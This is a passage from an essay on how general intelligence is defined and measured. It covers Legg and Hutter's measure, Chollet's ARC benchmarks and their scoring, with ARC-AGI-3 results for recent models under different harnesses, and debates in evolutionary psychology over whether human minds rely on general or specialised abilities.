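If we don't treat all problems as equally likely, we need some other way to weight them. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives more weight to simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. For each environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit. We multiply the expected reward in each environment by its weight, and the Σ means that we add up the results.

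Suppose a specialist earns the full reward of 1 in one environment that takes a 20-bit program to generate, and nothing elsewhere. Its score is about one millionth. A crude learner that earns only 0.1 in an environment generated by a 5-bit program adds 0.1/32, or about 0.003, to its score, which is more than 3,000 times as much. This is why a very simple learning program can outrank Deep Blue.

The formula avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because the weights are unequal, so some agents are better than others on average. But nobody can use it to calculate a person's score, because no program can compute K for every environment. The value also depends on the choice of programming language, and the formula doesn't account for how much computation an agent needs.

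Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, since no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. No finite system could reach the maximum score, but Legg and Hutter's measure comes in degrees. A system could score well by learning quickly in the simpler environments, even if it did badly in most of the others. People might be good at this. If so, they would be quite general by a standard defined without reference to people, though they would still be specialists if we gave every function equal weight.

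### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They formally define SAI as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They propose to measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, and from world models, which predict the consequences of actions, though their definition doesn't require either.

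They think a good definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions fail at least one of these tests. They say OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing.

SAI has a similar problem. We can time how long a system takes to learn one task, but to compare two systems we have to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the times. Of the tasks beyond human ability, Goldfeder and colleagues include only those with "utility", but they leave it to others to define the term. It also isn't clear whether they measure speed by elapsed time or by the amount of experience a system needs. A system can learn quickly by the first measure and extremely slowly by the second. An early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game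 StarCraft, trained for about two weeks in 2018 but played the equivalent of up to 200 years of games in that time.

The goal is also much closer to AGI than the new name suggests. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reported that LeCun accepts that machines can reach human-level intelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out that he expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. He also describes intelligence much as his opponents do. The Decoder, in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, reported LeCun's view that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

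SAI demands more than many definitions of AGI, since it requires superhuman performance and includes tasks that people can't do. The larger difference is that Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build specialists and combine them where necessary, with separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. But if a single learning method could quickly produce a specialist for almost any useful task, that method would be general in the sense that Yudkowsky and Hassabis have in mind, even if none of the specialists were.

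## The view that the human range is a practical yardstick

Anyone who wants to measure how general a system is has to choose some tasks and decide how to combine the results. Goldfeder and colleagues leave much of this open. Other researchers base the choices on people. They accept that people fall far short of universal intelligence, but people are the only example of broad intelligence that anyone can test. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls them "our only proof point of general intelligence". (ARC Prize is a foundation that runs tests of machine intelligence.)

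This view is about measurement and is compatible with different accounts of how human minds work. Engineers rated steam engines in horsepower without believing that nothing could be stronger than a horse, and someone who thinks human intelligence is specialized can still use it as a standard. But researchers who use this standard compare machines with people in quite different ways and reach different verdicts on the same machines.

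### Learning efficiently within the human range

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers usually measure the wrong thing, a machine's skill at a particular task such as a board game. Developers can increase this skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data, and the resulting system may be unable to learn anything else.

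Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong player must have learned, and could have learned many other things in the same way. We can't draw this conclusion about Deep Blue, because the intelligence that made it good at chess belonged to the people who designed it. Chollet thinks this explains why critics so often dismiss a machine's latest success as not really thinking. No single skill was ever good evidence of intelligence in a machine, so these critics can dismiss each new success without changing their standard, which others accuse them of doing.

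Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far a solution has to go beyond what the practice examples determine. If the test only repeats the practice examples, the difficulty is zero, and a system that memorises them gets no credit. Suppose two systems learn the same task equally well from 10 units of priors, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 10. The second system is five times as intelligent on this task, because it used 20 units in total rather than 100.

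The average covers only a chosen scope of tasks, and Chollet chooses tasks within the human range. He says he is measuring a human-like form of general intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, his formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice he needs a test that approximates it. A fair test also has to rely on knowledge that people and machines both start with, so Chollet designed one around what people seem to grasp very early in life, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist.

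### Percentiles of skilled adults

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took almost the opposite approach in 2023. Their "Levels of AGI" grade systems by what they can do, regardless of how they came to do it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the upper levels as "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th), and "superhuman" (better than everyone). An "emerging" level comes below these.

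Morris and colleagues apply the same levels to narrow and general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their examples, which include Siri as a competent narrow system and Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos. A competent AGI would have to reach the 50th percentile across most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought the systems of the time had reached only the emerging level of AGI. They don't require AGI to have a body, although *Defining AI Agents* notes that they think physical abilities add to a system's generality.

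Percentiles are easy to understand for a single task, but they set a surprisingly high standard when applied across many tasks. A typical accountant is about as good at accounting as the median accountant, but far worse at welding, nursing or playing the cello than the median person in those jobs. No person reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most skilled work, so a competent AGI would have far more breadth than any individual.

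The method also requires good data on how well people do each task, and such data are scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare machines with a well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and grouping those on which the scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how they adapted it. A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and drew up a list of ten from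 the rest. Each is worth 10 per cent of the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
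| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are for older models, but they show why a total can mislead. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and nothing for storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage would total 90 per cent, even if it forgot each day's work by the next morning. It might know a great deal but be unable to learn a job as people do, by getting better at it every week. If general intelligence is an ability to learn, memory storage probably deserves more than a tenth of the marks. Doubling its weight would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to about 52 per cent.

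The psychological theory doesn't settle several choices, including whether to use equal weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that researchers also have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory conditions to run them under, and how to combine the results. The definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a machine to perform well when prompted.

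Like the g factor, the theory also does not cover abilities that all people share equally, so a machine might lack one of them and still pass every test on the list.

### Do current systems already qualify?

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that large language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the university, reports that they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these.

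They also look for increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as we do when we judge other people, and reject the idea that one decisive test could settle the question. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, where they can point to a 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, more often than the actual humans. The next tier includes performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and few people ever reach the third.

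Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made this claim about earlier language models, comparing them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose.

Much of the argument is that machines should be judged by the same standards as people. People have false memories and are still considered generally intelligent, so proponents argue that the confident falsehoods critics point to in language models do not rule out general intelligence either. They make a similar argument about the lack of a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and his intelligence was not in doubt.

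This argument works well against people who expect a machine to be flawless. It is less convincing about memory, where GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Chen and colleagues could reply that some people with amnesia can't form lasting new memories either, and we still consider them intelligent. But those people gained their knowledge through many years of learning before they lost part of their ability to learn. Critics dispute whether a language model's training is enough like those years.

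*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, objects that they slip from talking about general intelligence to AGI. The shift matters a lot if AGI has to perform as well as skilled adults at most tasks, but makes no difference if AGI is simply a machine with general intelligence.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

If intelligence is the ability to learn, the best evidence would come from tasks that neither the person nor the machine has practised. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is an attempt to provide such tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be that objects fall down.

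Language models scored poorly on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score was still about 34 per cent in early 2024, although developers had scaled up these models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 per cent by doing a great deal of computation on each puzzle, at an estimated cost of $20,000 each.

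ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. Chollet and colleagues tested the puzzles on 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions, paying each person $115 to $150 to take part, plus $5 for each correct solution. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles had no clear effect on how well people did. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge.

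These results can give more than one human baseline. People solved 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted, or 75 per cent when Chollet and colleagues aggregated the results by puzzle. The baseline could also be set at 100 per cent, because at least two people solved each puzzle.

Such figures can be far apart. Suppose ten untrained people try the same ten puzzles, each person solves two, and each puzzle is solved by exactly two people. The group has then solved 100 per cent of the puzzles, while the average person has solved 20 per cent. The group figure shows that at least some untrained people can solve each puzzle, but not that an ordinary person would solve all ten.

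No model that Chollet and colleagues listed in May 2025 scored above 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The winners of that year's competition reached 24 per cent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, later reported that machines had overtaken people on the benchmark, and that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle. The post notes that ARC Prize's website gives the average human score as 60 per cent without making clear which puzzles this covers.

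The puzzles may also be less new to the machines than they once were. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt represented colours by numbers without saying which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as evidence that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so a private puzzle no longer requires much adaptation.

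### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Most of the games are private, and the foundation made these different from the public ones so that practising on the public games would help less.

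The foundation recorded results from 486 people on 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. Many games had six or more successful players. Again, "humans can solve 100%" means that some untrained people can solve each game, which the selection rule guarantees.

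The test scores machines by how many actions they need, because a player who understands a game quickly wastes fewer moves. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and uses the one in the middle as the baseline (the slower of the two middle ones if the number is even). A machine's score for the level is then:

(baseline actions / machine's actions)²

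There is an upper limit on the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more than early ones.

Suppose five of the ten people finish a level, in 8, 10, 12, 18 and 30 actions. The baseline is 12. A machine that takes 12 actions scores 100 per cent, one that takes 24 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 60 scores 4 per cent. By the same formula, the person who took 30 actions would score 16 per cent, and the five who didn't finish would score zero.

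momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, compares this to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The scoring makes people look perfect, the comment argues, while it severely punishes any machine that does slightly worse than they do. It is true that 100 per cent is not the average person's score, since people who fail a level have no effect on its baseline. But the baseline isn't the best player's performance either, and the foundation published its formula. Its reason for squaring the ratio is that a machine that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise still get half marks.

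### GPT-6 Astra's scores

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored almost nothing. That changed within six months:

| Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official test | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

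The GPT-5.5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and both Astra results, from 3 September 2026, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the model's memory.

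In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official test understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do because it lacked these two features. The effect on Astra was also large. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at the highest. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, since the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

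The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions in which people played, since a person remembers what they were thinking a few moves ago without having to write it down. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games, but says this was wrong for the best models.

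Machines still cost far more than people to play the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game plus bonuses. Cheaper systems score much lower. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where a system has nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet connection.

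ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Yet it does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it released the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. They are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so even a perfect score shows little about whether a system could learn a profession over several years. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention.

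The foundation's definition covers every skill that people can acquire, and no single set of games could sample them all, which answers a sceptic who might call this moving the goalposts. The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules efficiently, something that people seemed to do much better than machines.

### Which human?

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, objects to "human-level" partly because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. Even if researchers agreed on a representative person, that person's abilities would reflect the tasks their surroundings had prepared them for.

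Majumdar concludes that generality exists only relative to a particular mix of tasks and a budget of resources. In his framework, a system's generality is its average performance over the tasks, with common tasks counting for more. Suppose a person scores 0.9 on language tasks and 0.2 on arithmetic, while a machine scores 0.6 and 1. If 80 per cent of the tasks involve language and the rest involve arithmetic, the person averages 0.76 and the machine 0.68. If the two kinds are equally common, the person averages 0.55 and the machine 0.80, so the machine becomes the more general of the two even though neither's abilities have changed.

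The proposals differ on which humans to use as the yardstick, and the choice affects the result. An adult who never went to school would lose many of the marks that Hendrycks and colleagues give for mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge, which make up 30 per cent of the total, but might still be an excellent learner. ARC is designed to avoid this problem by requiring as little schooling as possible. Its games may still favour people who grew up with computers, though, and a sample from San Francisco is unlikely to be typical of people in general.

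Tools also make the comparison difficult. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The foundation cautions that these results aren't comparable with the human ones, because the people had no such tools, not even a scratch pad. But most human achievements depend on writing, instruments and computers, so a test that allows tools is a better measure of what people can get done than a test of the brain alone.

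Majumdar's objection holds against unqualified claims that a machine is "as general as a human", but it is much weaker against a claim that specifies the people, the tasks and the conditions. For example, we can check whether Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player, whatever we think of the choice of players. The standard is somewhat arbitrary, as is the length of a yard, so we can't treat a score of 100 per cent as a natural boundary between narrow and general minds.

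### Tests may not mean the same for machines

Even if the human standard is clearly defined, a machine that matches people on a test may not match them on other tasks. A vocabulary test is a fair guide to how well a child learns only because children pick up most words by listening and reading. A dictionary contains all the answers to the same test but can't learn anything.

Chollet's point about chess applies to intelligence tests as a whole. Psychologists can use a short test to predict how people will do at many other things because they have checked those predictions on people. Someone would have to check them again for machines. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues assess language models "the same way we evaluate human general intelligence". If the models' high olympiad scores come from training on a vast number of similar problems, that method overstates their general intelligence.

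ARC-AGI-3 is less vulnerable to this objection because it measures learning directly, but researchers can still inflate scores by preparing a system for particular games. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. This is why the foundation relies on private games and tries to exclude systems with strategies designed for the test.

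It is unclear how well these games predict other kinds of learning, even in people. People's backgrounds had no clear link to their results on ARC-AGI-2. This may mean that the puzzles don't depend on specialised knowledge, but we would also expect it if the puzzles had little to do with success at work or in mathematics. Researchers could test whether people and machines that learn the games quickly also learn quickly on the job.

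### What the three views disagree about

Some of the dispute about human generality would disappear if everyone specified which tasks and people they meant, but several factual questions would remain.

People who use the human range only as a yardstick don't have to decide whether people learn evolutionarily novel tasks with abilities that serve almost any kind of problem, or by reusing abilities that evolved for particular purposes. Yudkowsky expects a large role for general abilities, and LeCun emphasises specialisation.

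We also need to know how much the tasks have been adapted to people. Success at new tasks designed to fit human eyes, hands and memories is weaker evidence that people could cope with tasks nobody had adapted. It also matters how much of an achievement comes from one person's ability to learn and how much from the knowledge and cooperation of others.

For machines, the most important question is whether fast learning on one kind of task predicts fast learning on very different ones. If it doesn't, tests that use people as a yardstick will provide little evidence of generality beyond the tasks they contain.

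## Did evolution give people a general ability or reusable special ones?

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors were illiterate until the last few centuries. Natural selection can't have produced a mechanism for reading in that time, so people must read with abilities that evolved for something else. These might be domain-general abilities, which serve many kinds of problem, or domain-specific ones, such as recognising objects and understanding speech, that turned out to be useful for reading too.

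### Massive modularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularized the idea of mental modules in 1983. A module in his sense handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and is unaffected by what the person knows. Optical illusions are the standard example, because someone who knows that two lines are equally long may still see one as longer. Fodor thought that perception worked like this but reasoning did not. Massive modularity is the view that the whole mind, including reasoning, consists of special-purpose mechanisms.

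Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, suggest in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002) that people have evolved hundreds of specialized mechanisms, including ones for learning grammar, choosing mates and finding their way.

They argue that a purely general mechanism would have too many possibilities to consider. An animal that can take ten actions at each step and has to plan ten steps ahead has ten billion plans to choose from. If a specialised mechanism rules out all but two actions at each step, only 1,024 plans remain. Goldfeder and colleagues use similar logic in their 2026 argument that a system with finite energy should specialise.

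But animals can also learn what to ignore. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) point out that young animals pay attention to whatever their mothers are handling, so they can narrow their choices without built-in knowledge of the object. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not.

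Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which evolved, from secondary modules, which are skills that people or animals learn with effort and practise until they become automatic. Reading must be a secondary module because nobody is born with the skill, yet fluent readers can't look at a familiar word without reading it. So being fast and automatic is poor evidence that a skill evolved.

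### How special-purpose parts could improvise

A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can return home in a straight line. Cosmides and Tooby call this dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems. The Greeks who built the Trojan horse had improvisational intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Cosmides and Tooby accept that people have more of this ability than any other animal. They admit that nobody can fully explain it, but they suggest what an explanation might include.

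People can handle a wide range of problems partly because they have many specialised mechanisms, each of which extends that range. This can't be the whole explanation, because mechanisms for grammar and for choosing mates don't together enable people to build rockets. Cosmides and Tooby give more weight to new combinations of familiar elements. People can think of a man as a physical object, an animal, someone with beliefs or somebody's son. These categories are all ancient, but the combination that matters in a given situation may never have come up before. Similarly, a hunter can use what he knows about bison anatomy when he makes a weapon to kill them.

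If this is right, people should get stuck when the elements themselves are new, and Cosmides and Tooby think they do.

Combining information is also risky. "The mushrooms here are edible" is useful to someone gathering food here, but someone three miles away who relied on it could die. If every belief could freely affect every other, one mistake could lead to many more. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind has a "scope syntax", a system of tags that record where, when and for whom information holds. Such tags would let someone who knows that Bo believes his arrows are at the camp predict that he will look there, even after a thief has hidden them by the stream.

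The same system would let people reason about things that haven't happened. A parent about to put a knife near the edge of a counter can imagine a toddler reaching for it. Imagining the scene brings in knowledge about objects, bodies and what toddlers want, which real events would normally trigger. The parent's mind has to keep the conclusion separate from its record of real events, or the parent would believe the toddler was already hurt. Cosmides and Tooby call this separation decoupling. An engineer who thinks about how an unbuilt spacecraft might fail seems to be doing something similar.

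The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa complains in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004) that Cosmides and Tooby never explain how specialised mechanisms come to work together. The two write, for instance, that people could use stored knowledge more widely "if a way could be found" to activate it without the usual trigger.

Another difficulty is that a system that can combine the results of almost any mechanisms, on almost any subject, is itself domain-general. Cosmides and Tooby have moved the generality from the parts of the mind to the connections between them. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* (2003) accepts this. It describes general mechanisms, especially those that control working memory, which use information from modules to attempt new problems. These mechanisms make mistakes, but they are valuable when nobody has a ready-made solution.

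### Is general intelligence an adaptation to novelty?

Kanazawa thinks general intelligence is itself a module whose special purpose is dealing with novelty. In his account, life on the African savanna changed so little that people could mostly rely on evolved solutions. Occasionally, though, lightning set fire to the bush near a camp, or a flash flood cut someone off from the rest of the group. People who could reason their way out of such emergencies were more likely to survive. We now need to reason all the time because we have filled the world with new things.

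He therefore predicts that people who score high on g, the common factor in intelligence tests, will be better than others at evolutionarily novel problems but no better at problems their distant ancestors also faced.

The Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle, is one way to test this. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong, often by choosing A and 4. They do much better if the cards represent people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Nearly everyone sees that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, even though the logic is the same. Cosmides attributes the difference to a mechanism for detecting cheats.

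If Kanazawa is right, intelligence should help people solve the puzzle about letters and numbers but not the one about drinkers. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and three colleagues studied how individuals differ on such puzzles, and he described the work in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* in Scientific American. According to Burkart and colleagues, Kaufman's team found that general intelligence predicts how well people reason even in evolutionarily familiar situations. This counts against Kanazawa's second prediction.

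Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, make the more basic objection that Kanazawa needs a mechanism inside each person, whereas g describes differences between people. They compare g to birth weight, which may affect people's health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, statisticians might still infer differences in birth weight from its effects, just as they infer g from test scores, but birth weight isn't a mechanism inside anyone. In their view, even if people have a module for novel problems, it can't be g, and the evidence for g doesn't show that the module exists.

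This refutes Kanazawa's claim about g but leaves open whether people evolved some mechanism for dealing with novelty. It would be odd to call such a mechanism domain-specific. A bush fire and a flooded river have little in common except that nobody has a ready-made solution to either. A mechanism that helped people with both, and with many other kinds of emergency, would be domain-general in what it does, regardless of why it evolved.

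### General intelligence in other animals

If other animals have general intelligence, it can't depend entirely on language or on anything else that only people have. Burkart and colleagues think the evidence increasingly suggests that some animals do have it. For example, mice with higher overall scores on learning tasks are better at working out the meaning of a new item by elimination. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks and found a common factor in their scores. About half the variation in this factor was heritable, and the results were similar when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

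Several commentaries published with the review dispute what these correlations mean. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch expect them in most species, whether or not the animals have general intelligence. Most mutations that affect a complex system make it work worse, so a mutation that affects several mental abilities will usually harm all of them. Similarly, old cars tend to have worse brakes and worse headlights, even though the two don't share a mechanism. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also object to drawing conclusions about how minds work from what they regard as a statistical abstraction.

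In their reply, Burkart and colleagues agree that a common factor isn't enough to show a general ability. They propose checking whether learned abilities correlate more strongly with each other than abilities that come from evolved modules do. If the factor reflects only general health, both sets of correlations should be equally strong.

A more direct test is whether animals can use an evolved ability for a new purpose. Some birds, for example, have an excellent memory for where they have stored food. If they could use it equally well for other things, it would not be purely domain-specific. Burkart and colleagues report that animals' abilities sometimes transfer to other uses, sometimes transfer only partially, and sometimes don't transfer at all.

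Federica Amici, Josep Call and Filippo Aureli suggest that we don't have to choose between one general ability and a collection of modules. An ability can specialise in an operation, such as making inferences or holding information in memory, rather than in a subject, such as food or mates. Several such abilities could each help with many kinds of problem. This fits the view that people are general learners, because that view doesn't require a single general ability.

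Even behaviour that looks like pure instinct may draw on such abilities. Ivo Jacobs and Peter Gärdenfors note that kittens are born with a tendency to chase small moving objects but can also wait for the right moment to pounce and remember where they last saw their target.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between hiding places, judging which of two quantities was larger, and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone else, following a person's gaze, and understanding what someone was trying to do.

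On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the answers correct, while the orangutans got about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and both kinds of ape about half that.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are better at everything from the start. A two-year-old's brain is already much larger than a chimpanzee's. If a bigger brain improved all mental abilities about equally, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special social skills, which let children learn from those around them.

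However, the comparison may exaggerate the social difference. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the apes, unlike the children, were dealing with a member of another species.

The results also don't rule out a general advantage in human adults. Human children mature slowly, and many of the chimpanzees were much older than the children. Human adults can do physics, which no chimpanzee can learn. A general ability to learn could explain this if its effects take years to build up. Herrmann and colleagues could instead argue that children spend those years learning from other people.

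When Herrmann's team reanalysed the data in 2010, they found no single general factor in either species. Two factors best explained the chimpanzees' results and three best explained the children's, one of which was purely social. Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues replied that many of the tasks were too easy to reveal differences among the children. As they removed the tasks on which the children varied least, the children's advantage over the chimpanzees correlated more strongly with how closely each remaining task was related to g. The correlation was almost perfect when only three tasks remained, but three data points are very weak evidence.

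Learning from others may even reduce the need for general intelligence. Andrew Whiten observes that chimpanzees crack nuts only in the far west of Africa, although suitable nuts and stones are available elsewhere. Most chimpanzees apparently can't invent the technique, but experiments show they can learn it by watching. Children rely on others so heavily that they copy actions that obviously do nothing. This makes individual children look less rational, but it helps them acquire cumulative culture, including the ability to read.

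### How the brain learns to read

Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that people learn to read by "neuronal recycling". In their view, evolution gave the brain circuits that have particular strengths but that experience can still change. People can learn a new skill only if one of these circuits already does something similar enough and is flexible enough to adapt. Learning changes the circuit without completely erasing its earlier organisation, which continues to affect how people learn and use the skill.

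For reading, one such circuit is the visual word form area, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back. It responds strongly to written words and is in nearly the same place in readers of very different scripts. People with damage there can lose the ability to read but still speak, and even write sentences that they then can't read. Reading is far too recent to have an evolved module of its own, although these findings are what we would expect if it had one.

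In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal to see how literacy affects the region. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The better people could read, the more strongly the region responded to text. In the illiterate adults, it responded to faces and objects instead. Those who had learned as adults showed many of the same changes as those who had learned as children, so the circuit remains flexible long after early childhood.

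In the better readers, the region responded slightly less to faces. This suggested that reading competes with older uses of the same tissue, but later studies have found little sign of any loss. In a 2019 study, Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues scanned about 90 people in India and found that literacy increased responses to text without reducing responses to other things. Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned ten children repeatedly during their first year of school. Patches of brain that had responded weakly to pictures of tools came to respond to words, while the patches that responded to faces kept doing so.

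The region is also active when people blind from birth read Braille, so it isn't purely visual. Its connections may matter as much as its ability to process shapes. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. They could predict where each child's word area would be at eight from the child's brain connections at five.

### Which new skills are easy to learn

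If people learn by reusing older circuits, they should find a new skill easier the more closely it resembles something the brain already does. A skill that is simple in itself could still be hard for people if it lacks that resemblance.

Letters are easy to recognise partly because people designed them to be. In 2006, Mark Changizi and colleagues compared writing systems with natural scenes and found that the arrangements of lines common in one are also common in the other. An L or a T, for instance, resembles the shape formed where the edges of objects meet.

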